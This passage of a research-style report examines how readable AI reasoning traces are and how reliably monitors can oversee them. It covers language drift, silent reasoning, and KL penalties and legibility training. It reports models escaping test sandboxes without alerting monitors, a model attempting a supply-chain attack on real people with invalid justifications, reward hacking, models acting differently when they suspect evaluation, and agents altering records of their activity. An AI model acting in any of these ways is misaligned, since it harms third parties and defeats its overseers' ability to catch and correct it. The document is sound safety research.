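Still, monitoring models by reading their reasoning has worked well in tests. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, looked for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. A monitor that read the reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini this way, even though o3-mini is the stronger model. *Monitoring Monitorability* confirms the advantage of reading the reasoning in a broader set of tests and reports that longer reasoning traces are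 typically easier to monitor.

### What each kind of drift costs a reader

Repetitive loops probably do the least harm. When o3 repeated a 14-word phrase 14 times, its reader lost time but very little information, and a simple program could have removed the copies. But a tired reader might stop before reaching an important sentence. Mixed languages are also manageable if the foreign words keep their usual meanings, because a translator can then make sense of them.

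Shorthand reasoning takes more work to read. An expert might decode one of Claude Mythos 5's card-puzzle traces, but couldn't do the same for hundreds of alerts a day. Experts are also hardest to find for difficult tasks, where this kind of text seems most common.

Shifted meanings are worse, because the reader doesn't know there is anything to decode. Suppose a model with o3's vocabulary is repairing a sports website and writes "make sure the scoreboard shows a pass". A reader would assume the scoreboard was a feature of the site. But the model might be using the word to mean the program that grades its work, in which case it could be planning to cheat. A search for the word "grader" would also miss the sentence.

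Strange text wouldn't work as a warning sign for o3, which used words like "marinade" about as often on science questions as in tests of its honesty. Suppose a model cheats on 10 of 10,000 tasks, and strange words appear in 30% of its traces whether it cheats or not. Flagging strange words would produce 3,000 alerts, of which about 3 would be for cheating, the same proportion as if the overseer had picked traces at random. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where it is easy to have the model try again, but this one wouldn't help because its alerts are unrelated to whether the model cheated.

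### Can another model read what people cannot?

Another model can sometimes read reasoning that people can't. Models read ciphers and the dense BabelTele shorthand much better than most people, and some evidence suggests they can use odd reasoning traces too. METR (2026) tested whether models could complete a side task in secret while another model watched. When the agent was GPT-5, giving the monitor its reasoning traces raised the catch rate by over 50 percentage points. GPT-5 also wrote "Ear illusions" in the excerpt METR had published earlier, so its traces were evidently useful to a monitor despite their odd vocabulary. The comparison doesn't show how much the strange lines hindered the monitor, though, because much of GPT-5's reasoning is clear, and the monitor may have relied on the clear parts.

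The traces helped much less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. Monitors also caught the model very often without seeing any reasoning, which left less room for improvement.

METR also found that when a monitor could not read the traces, its chances of catching the agent depended on how capable it was compared with the agent. METR measured capability by *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. This makes readable reasoning more valuable than the catch rates alone suggest, because a developer may have good reasons to trust an older, weaker model more than the new one it is checking. GPT-4o's success with o3-mini shows that a weaker model can monitor a stronger one when it can read the stronger model's reasoning.

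Drift puts monitoring by an older model at risk, because the older model may not have learned the new vocabulary. Sullivan and Koller found that even separately trained runs of the same small model could have trouble interpreting one another's text. A copy of the drifted model would probably interpret the words correctly, but it might also share the fault the developer is looking for. A monitor that can't interpret a phrase such as "vantage illusions parted" may give a fluent guess instead of flagging the phrase as unclear, and Schoen's experience with o3 suggests that several incompatible guesses would fit.

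### Clear reasoning can also mislead

Illegible text is only one way monitoring can fail. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident from July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack during one of AISI's tests of hacking ability. Such an attack tampers with software or services that other people rely on, and this one targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test.

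When the investigators recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. A monitor could understand every word of such reasoning and still be misled, especially if it couldn't check whether the people were real. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

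| Problem | What the monitor receives | Would ordinary wording help? |
|---|---|---|
| Language drift | Text that it can't follow or misreads | Yes |
| Invalid justification | Clear text with a false argument | Only by making the argument easier to check |
| Deliberate control of the text | Clear text with something left out | No |
| Silent reasoning | Little or no text about the plan | No |

By late 2026, developers and AISI were reporting more evidence about the last two problems than about drift. GPT-6 Astra is the main case. In its model card, as quoted by The Stack, OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can oversee Astra through its reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. This complaint differs from the one about o3, whose text is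 plentiful but strange.

### Can models control what they write?

*Controllability* is a model's ability to shape its reasoning text, for example by leaving something out. A model with very little of it would struggle to hide a plan even if it tried. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) provides a baseline. OpenAI created more than 13,000 tasks by taking problems from existing benchmarks and adding an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain keywords. A model's score is the share of its reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

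The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often interpreted the instructions correctly, wrote that they were failing to follow them, and then kept failing. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. Automatically searching for prompts that increased control worked better on the instructions used in the search, but the improvement mostly disappeared on new kinds of instruction.

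Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score of one small model, OLMo-3-7B, to less than a tenth of its starting value. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time. It warned that following an instruction about lowercase letters is only a stand-in for hiding a harmful plan, and said it didn't know why the scores were so low.

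Even then, not every model scored low. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning, stronger than any later model up to October. Nobody noticed when it came out because OpenAI's test didn't exist yet.

In November, OpenAI published a less reassuring study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, in which Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined how different stages of building a model affect its controllability and its ability to reason without written steps. They found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase controllability. Reasoning without written steps improved with lower perplexity in the pretrained model and with some changes to the architecture. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning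 as developers scale them up.

The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the one from March. Both could be true if the effect depends on the training tasks. OLMo's reinforcement learning used only mathematics tasks, which didn't reward it for following instructions about style. Commercial models train on many kinds of task, some of which require following detailed instructions. This explanation is a guess, but even if it is wrong, the March result can't support a general rule that more reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to control.

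Pachocki and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can leave out its plans, or solve a problem without writing out the steps, may still write them down, but the developer can no longer be sure that it had to.

### Reasoning without text

The limit on silent reasoning comes from the number of layers, so a change of architecture can raise it. In a *looped transformer*, the activations pass through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. With L layers and r passes, the longest chain of steps that needs no text grows from about

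$$L \quad \text{to} \quad r \times L$$

An ordinary model with 100 layers could take about 100 steps in a row. Passing through those layers four times would allow about 400 steps without giving the overseer any more text to read. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, according to draganover (2026) in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Other experimental designs feed lists of numbers back into the model instead of words, and Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

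That post, published on 5 December, is mainly about pretraining. Its evidence is that, across models, lower perplexity after pretraining correlates strongly with how much the fine-tuned version can do without written reasoning. Perplexity here is measured on ordinary text, so it doesn't measure how strange the model's own reasoning looks. A plausible explanation is that pretraining rewards models that can reason silently. If a textbook gives an answer without the working, a model can predict that answer well only by doing the working silently.

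A correlation alone can't show that lower perplexity is the cause, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger. But OpenAI's November study, which focused on the effects of pretraining, found the same relationship. If this relationship holds, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because lowering perplexity is the aim of pretraining. draganover asks all leading companies to publish how silent reasoning changes with perplexity in their models, as OpenAI has done.

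Models' ability to reason without writing has already grown faster than some forecasts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures this ability by the length of task, in the time it takes a person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate without writing any reasoning. It estimates that Astra's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full range is wider, from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solves nearly every problem in the test and few harder ones are available. The same researchers' earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that the time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

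### AISI's tests

In May 2026, AISI published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report on how overseeing AI could become harder, based partly on 25 expert interviews. Taylor's personal view at the time was that oversight was "pretty decent" and that people could usually catch models that misbehaved on purpose. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

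The Chinese news site ifeng reported that, without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

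In another experiment, the monitor could see a model's actions but not its reasoning. AISI had models try to get out of simulated *sandboxes*, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32% of its attempts.

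These percentages leave out the runs in which a model refused, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. Counting those, it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The percentages combine skill at escaping with skill at avoiding notice, so a model could score higher just by being a better programmer. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

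The experiment didn't test illegible reasoning, but a monitor that can't understand a trace is in much the same position as one that never received it. The results suggest that monitoring without a trace is getting harder.

Models also behave differently when they suspect someone is watching. In one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of its runs whether it was in an evaluation, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. The readable text a model writes in a test may therefore not be representative of what it writes elsewhere.

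More encouragingly, the reasoning of OpenAI's agents remained transparent when they tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

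### How much should oversight depend on reading?

Some argue that developers should keep models' reasoning readable, even if doing so has drawbacks. Korbak, who worked on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote when Astra came out that monitoring reasoning "has no good substitute now". In the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues had suggested that a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to monitor during training. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), written after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, argues that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize the models.

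A company that alone gives up capability to keep its models' reasoning readable may fall behind its competitors. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. Constantin also notes that the European Union's code of practice has developers report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that companies publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much monitors gain from reading the reasoning. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them published all four. Such figures would at least show a company whether its competitors were also giving up capability for readability.

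People who want to preserve readable reasoning disagree about how strictly to do so. Korbak and colleagues say a small loss of monitorability could be worth accepting if training the reasoning directly made a model much safer. But the model may only look safer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing models for bad thoughts made them hide their intent.

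Another view, taken in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), is that reading a model's reasoning should add to other methods of oversight without replacing them. METR's results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 support this, since monitors caught that model very often from its actions alone. But the methods may fail together. A more capable model is likely to be better both at reasoning silently and at making harmful actions look routine, so combining the two kinds of monitoring may not make oversight reliable. Monitors that look directly at a model's activations might fail less often in such cases, but in 2025 Korbak and colleagues thought that turning interpretability research into reliable oversight tools would take further breakthroughs.

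Developers can also rely mainly on safeguards that don't require reading the model's reasoning, such as withholding passwords, cutting off internet access and requiring a person to approve certain actions. These work equally well whether the model reasons in English, in shorthand or without writing anything. For example, a model can't use a password it doesn't have, however well it justifies doing so. If a developer expects readable reasoning to disappear anyway, these safeguards are the sensible ones to focus on.

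But useful agents need some access, and restrictions don't stop an agent from misusing the access it still has. An agent with permission to edit a company's code can damage that code without breaking any rule. Restrictions also do little to help investigators explain an incident afterwards. In the supply-chain case, blocking network access would have protected the targets, but investigators learned from the model's written reasoning how it had justified attacking them.

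## Which penalties keep text close to ordinary language?

A reward for correct answers doesn't constrain the wording, so developers who want readable text have to add something that does. The best-known addition is the KL penalty, which penalizes a model when its outputs diverge from those of a reference model. In the games between agents, it restored most of the grammar, and a similar penalty made prompts found by search less strange. How well it works on reasoning depends on how much a model gains by writing strangely.

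### How the KL penalty changes the odds

Write y for a whole text, r(y) for its reward, π<sub>0</sub> for the reference model and β for the strength of the penalty. Training then maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

At the best possible π, moving a tiny amount of probability from one text to another can't raise J. An extra bit of probability must therefore be worth the same on every text. Differentiating J with respect to π(y) gives that worth, which has to equal some constant c:

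$$r(y) - \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1 \right) = c$$

Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same proof. The result is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s to work on language models, which largely rediscovered it.

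In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, and the reward is the evidence that updates it. Without the penalty, the best model would write only the highest-scoring texts. The paper cites studies of translation, summarization and storytelling in which training on reward alone made the output less fluent and less varied.

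For a shorthand trace s and a plain one p, Z cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(p)} = \frac{\pi_0(s)}{\pi_0(p)}\, e^{(r(s) - r(p))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model is a million times less likely to write the shorthand than the plain trace. If both earn the same reward, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays at one in a million, whatever the value of β. If the shorthand earns 0.1 more, perhaps because it leads to the right answer 10 percentage points more often, the result depends heavily on β:

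| β | Shorthand traces for each plain one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000003 |
| 0.04 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.0072 | about 1 |
| 0.005 | 485 |
| 0.001 | 3 × 10<sup>37</sup> |

The shorthand scores higher once β falls below 0.1/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.0072. The penalty therefore prevents drift that doesn't increase the reward, but allows drift that increases it by more than the penalty.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, treat the unchanging ratio as a problem because it keeps rare but correct solutions rare. They propose raising the reward of such solutions until all good ones are equally likely. This helps if the rare solution is a clever proof, but it would also make a shorthand that works exactly as well as English just as likely as English, up from one in a million.

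### A small test with and without the penalty

The formula describes the best solution, which real training may not reach. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) ran an experiment close to the example in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most events had a longer and a shorter correct wording, for instance with or without an optional "that".

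With no penalty on KL divergence or length, the share of short wordings ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. Neither wording received a higher reward, so chance determined which one the model favored. This qualifies Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point without a penalty. The model may stay close to that point on average but still move far from it on a choice that doesn't affect the reward.

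When Clark and colleagues penalized length, the short wording got more reward, and every run without a KL penalty settled on it almost exclusively. With a KL penalty of β = 0.04, its share grew more gradually as the length penalty increased. This is roughly what the formula predicts. If two wordings start out equally likely and the short one gets 0.1 more reward, its share should be 92% at that β and practically 100% with no KL penalty.

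The models also started dropping "that" in constructions they hadn't been trained on. The preference for brevity spread to unrelated constructions only without the KL penalty, and then to only one of the four types tested. So the penalty may also limit side effects, but the experiment used a small model with three seeds per setting, and all the wordings were ordinary English.

### Why many recipes weaken or drop it

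DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 with β set to 0.001. At that value, the shorthand in the example needs an advantage of only 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, to offset the penalty.

The same β also limits the total drift. The best model under this objective can't score worse than the starting model, so its penalty can't exceed the reward it gains. If the reward is based only on accuracy, that gain is at most 1, so the divergence is at most 1/β, or 1,000 nats per problem. In the earlier example, a hundred tokens of pure gibberish added about 1,080 nats. The penalty would therefore rule out thousands of tokens of gibberish per trace, but it would allow about 90, or a much longer trace that is slightly odd throughout.

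DeepSeek loosened the limit further. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that the company wanted to balance exploration against stability. It therefore replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. After each replacement, the drift so far costs nothing. If every stretch of training reached its best solution, k stretches would have the same effect as one stretch with a penalty k times weaker:

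$$\frac{\pi_k(s)}{\pi_k(p)} = \frac{\pi_0(s)}{\pi_0(p)}\, e^{k\,(r(s) - r(p))/\beta}$$

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, which makes 26 stretches. Even with β at 0.1, the shorthand in the example would win after 14.

Other papers, including *DAPO*, drop the penalty. *Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, explains that the penalty requires keeping a second model in memory and running it on every attempt. Mistral also found that its model diverged substantially with or without the penalty.

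The penalty's effect on performance seems to depend on the task. In *APO* (2025), a model for images and text learned faster without the penalty, then got worse at reasoning and forgot some of its general abilities. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a penalty weight (β) as small as 0.0001 prevented this. In the translation experiments of *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), responses grew longer without the penalty, but most of the improvement in quality came before this.

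The evidence about readability is less direct. A weak penalty doesn't reliably prevent language mixing, since R1-Zero had one and still mixed languages. Training without a penalty doesn't necessarily produce gibberish. Mistral used none and often saw English, Chinese and Russian words mixed together in early experiments, but describes the text as coherent. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model at several values of β and having people read the traces.

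DAPO reports gibberish and repeated words, mostly in extremely long attempts, and changes how the algorithm counts tokens in response. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt, so each token in a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens is discouraged only a tenth as much as one in a failed attempt of 1,000. DAPO gives every token the same weight, so gibberish in a long failed attempt is discouraged as strongly as in a short one. This raised the score on the AIME mathematics competition only from 41% to 42%, but it made training more stable. However, it discourages gibberish only in attempts that fail.

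### Rewards for keeping to one language

Developers can also reward a visible feature of the text. For R1, DeepSeek added the share of words in the target language to the reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

If the target language is English, a 1,000-word trace with 50 words in Chinese gets a language reward of 0.95. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, so this much mixing increases the expected total reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. A single foreign word in a 10,000-word trace lowers the language reward by 0.0001.

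Later training recipes use different rules. Magistral gets its bonus only if a language classifier labels the problem, reasoning and answer as the same language. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish or French, has no KL penalty and scores the reasoning separately from the rest of the output. *Think Natively* (2025) uses the strictest rule.

| Recipe | What the language reward depends on | Size |
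|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Share of words in the target language | 0 to 1 |
| *Magistral* | Same language in problem, reasoning and answer | 0.1 or nothing |
| *ReasonXL* | Classifier's score, 60% for the reasoning and 40% for the rest | Weight of 0.2 |
| *Think Natively* | Only the question's language in the reasoning and answer | 0, or −1 for any violation |

These rules penalize a stray word very differently. DeepSeek's rule gives a small penalty for one Chinese word in an English trace. Mistral's probably gives none, because the classifier would still label the trace English. If the detector flags the word, the rule in *Think Natively* penalizes it as heavily as a trace written entirely in Chinese.

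Mistral also translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages so that the model would practise following the user's language. It reports that with these changes, the model mixed languages very little and performed just as well on reasoning tasks.

### Does mixing languages help a model reason?

DeepSeek measured the slight loss from its language reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from the same readable examples as R1. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on, while with it the share of words in the right language stayed stable. The model trained with the reward had comparable scores in mathematics and slightly lower scores in coding. DeepSeek doesn't say how much scores vary between runs, so a slight drop on one benchmark could be chance.

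Sullivan and Koller cite this loss as possible support for their theorem that a cap on drift also caps reward. The loss would also be consistent with mixed language helping the model, for instance because it learned some technique mainly from Chinese text.

But almost any second reward could reduce performance. GRPO compares attempts by their total reward. If two attempts are equally correct and one contains more foreign words, the algorithm favours the other, and that part of the update doesn't improve correctness. A reward for ending every sentence with a full stop might have the same effect. The language reward may also wrongly penalize code, where many names and commands aren't words in any human language. That might be why only coding got worse. Mistral removed code and formulas before checking the language and reports no loss in performance, which fits this guess but doesn't prove it.

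Two experiments could distinguish between these explanations. A developer could replace the language reward with an equally large reward for some harmless feature of style and see whether coding scores fell by as much. They could also translate the foreign words in half-finished traces and let the model continue. If its accuracy stayed the same, the choice of language wasn't improving it.

Studies that force a model to reason in a particular language find clearer losses. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found that controlling the language a model thinks in reduces its accuracy. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models often ignored an instruction to reason in a given language. A stronger prompting method made them comply but often reduced accuracy, and accuracy was lower in languages with little training data, such as Swahili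 and Yoruba.

Those losses mostly show that models reason less well in languages they know less well. They are weak evidence of what an English-speaking overseer would lose by keeping a model in English, usually its strongest language. Magistral's results on translated versions of AIME show how hard it is to separate the effect of constraining a model's language from the effect of its knowing that language less well. Reasoning in the language of the question, the model solved 73.6% of the problems in English, 69.3% in Spanish and 63.7% in Chinese. Mistral suggests that the language constraint may have caused the gap, but its base model, which had no such constraint, showed a gap of roughly the same size.

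Letting a model reason in any language doesn't reliably keep its answers in the requested one. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), reasoning models kept less reliably to the requested language as tasks got harder, while models without reasoning training stayed fairly stable. In a further test, two reasoning models could reason in any language as long as they answered in the requested one. On the hardest tasks, one model answered in the right language less than 90% of the time for six of eight languages, and the other fell below 90% for seven.

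### Readable examples and filtered traces

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can give a model a readable style to start from. Developers call this step a *warm start* and its training examples *cold-start data*. DeepSeek built its examples for R1 from R1-Zero's reasoning. The company collected several of R1-Zero's attempts at each of thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format, using rules to catch repetition and mixed languages. People rewrote some of these traces in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, translating the reasoning into the question's language where necessary, and people checked the results.

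DeepSeek says it rewrote the reasoning mainly to make R1 more pleasant to use. The rewritten reasoning uses "I" where R1-Zero tended to use "we", and DeepSeek warns that this vivid style may lead users to trust R1 more than they should.

After the first phase of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek generated new traces and again filtered them, keeping only correct ones without mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 remained. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original base model on these and about 200,000 other examples, instead of continuing with the model that had written the traces. This discarded any drift in the trained weights except what survived in the filtered text. It then ran a last phase of reinforcement learning.

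Similarly, with seeded iterated learning in the translation game, the language began to drift again once the imitation rounds stopped. R1 also started mixing languages again in its last training phase.

The scores after each stage give some idea of the cost:

| Stage | AIME | Chinese olympiad | GPQA science questions | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| Base model after the warm start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
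| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| After fine-tuning on filtered traces | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The warm start alone left the model far behind R1-Zero in mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Later training recovered most of the difference. The finished R1 is well ahead of R1-Zero in coding and slightly ahead on AIME, but still behind on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. DeepSeek changed the data and the aims of training along with the style, so none of these gaps measures the effect of readability alone on performance.

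Results from Mistral's smaller model suggest that a warm start needn't hurt. Mistral fine-tuned the model on correct traces from the larger Magistral, then applied reinforcement learning. It scored 70.7% on AIME, compared with 65.4% after fine-tuning alone and 65.8% after reinforcement learning alone. The larger model had already trained with the language bonus, so its traces were probably mostly free of language mixing.

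### Familiar words with new meanings

None of these methods checks what a word means. Suppose a larger model picks up the habit of Sullivan and Koller's small one and writes "the cost of the dog is $80" when it means the cost of grooming. Here is how that line would probably fare beside two stranger ones:

| Line in an English trace | Language reward | Filter for mixing and repetition | KL penalty |
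|---|---|---|---|
| "The cost of the dog is $80" | Full | Passes | Very small |
| "So 总共 $80" ("So $80 in total") | Reduced | Fails | Moderate |
| "But vantage illusions parted" | Full | Passes | Large |

The line from o3's reasoning gets the maximum language score because all four words are English. The KL penalty would at least discourage it, since few models would predict those words in the middle of a chemistry problem.

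The line about the dog gets past all of these penalties. If the reference model gives "grooming" a probability of 40% at that point and "dog" 5%, the log probability of "dog" is lower by ln 8, or about 2.1 nats. With β at 0.001, choosing "dog" reduces the reward by about 0.002. The penalty is even smaller the next time, because once "the cost of the dog" is in the context, the reference model gives the phrase a higher probability.

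Pictures stopped such swaps in the translation game, but a reasoning trace usually has no picture to compare it with. Keeping only traces that reach the right answer doesn't help, because the model that writes "dog" for "grooming" also reads it that way. It still gets the right total, so the trace goes into the next round of training examples.

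## Can a model be trained to write reasoning that others can follow?

A developer can reward text that someone other than the writer can use, for example to check the answer or predict what the model will do, instead of penalizing unlikely tokens or foreign words. Such a reader might catch the swap of "dog" for "grooming". Someone who takes "the cost of the dog is $80" literally would expect the next steps to treat $80 as the price of a dog, and would notice when they don't.

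### Solutions that a weaker model can check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school arithmetic and at first rewarded it only for correct answers. The model began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. A small KL penalty didn't prevent this.

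OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) measured how much training hurt legibility by giving 75 people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. People became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, and they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. This test is more demanding than asking whether a text reads well, because people have to spot the mistakes.

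The remedy was a *prover-verifier game*. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each is correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. Its examples come from the original prover and, in later rounds, from the provers of earlier rounds too.
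2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning in two roles, which its prompt assigns. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it should write wrong ones that do.

Both models start every round from their original weights, so only the verifier's set of examples changes between rounds. A wrong solution that the verifier accepts as correct in one round becomes a training example in the next. The sneaky role therefore makes it harder to get a solution accepted on style alone.

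Write V′ for the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for that batch of attempts. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it doesn't} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

In the helpful role, a correct solution that is less convincing than average gets a reward of −1, while a wrong one that is slightly more convincing than average gets only a small penalty. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, and that the verifier learned to recognize the styles rather than the mistakes.

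After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge solutions from before training. In OpenAI's example, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is three. The original model wrote that Shawna is 3² = 9 years old, which is correct but leaves the reader to work out why it squared the number. After five rounds, the model restated that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya and then multiplied 3 by 3.

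Training with the prover-verifier game improved accuracy only half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report final accuracies of 60% with the game and 80% with rewards for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

The results depend heavily on the verifier's size. With a verifier ten times smaller still, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. With one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge. A verifier that trains on the prover's solutions could also learn the prover's private meanings, as the listeners did in the picture games. The results with people suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in school arithmetic, but Kirchner and colleagues didn't test harder subjects. The method also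 requires problems with known answers.

### Leaving the explanation to a second model

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that some of the tax may come from using one text both to find the answer and to justify it. Kim and Lee used a separate model for each task. They first trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7B, only for correct answers. They then trained a second model, the translator, to turn the solver's work into a solution that a small verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer.

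The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A single model trained in a version of the original game got 22.3%. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of a translator. The single model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say may have been another main cause of its low score. The translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds, but nobody tested whether people could judge them better.

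A translator is much more useful for checking an answer than for learning why the model chose it. In the example of the professor's note, a translation could be easy to check and still leave out the note. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same answer as the original, which is a much weaker requirement than accurately showing how the model reached that answer.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

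*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) separately measures whether a model uses its own reasoning and whether another model can use that reasoning.

*Causal importance* measures how much the answer depends on the trace. They cut a trace after its first k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p<sub>k</sub> of the answer it gave with the full trace. For a trace of T tokens, the score is

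$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k, p_T)$$

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 95% after the full trace. An earlier point contributes about 0.005 (with natural logarithms) if the probability there was already 90%, but about 0.43 if it was only 10%. A score near zero means the model had practically settled on its answer before it started reasoning.

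The score also depends on when the answer becomes clear. If the probability jumps from 10% to 95% halfway through the trace, the score is only about 0.22, even if the model spends the second half usefully checking its work. A reward for causal importance might therefore discourage checking.

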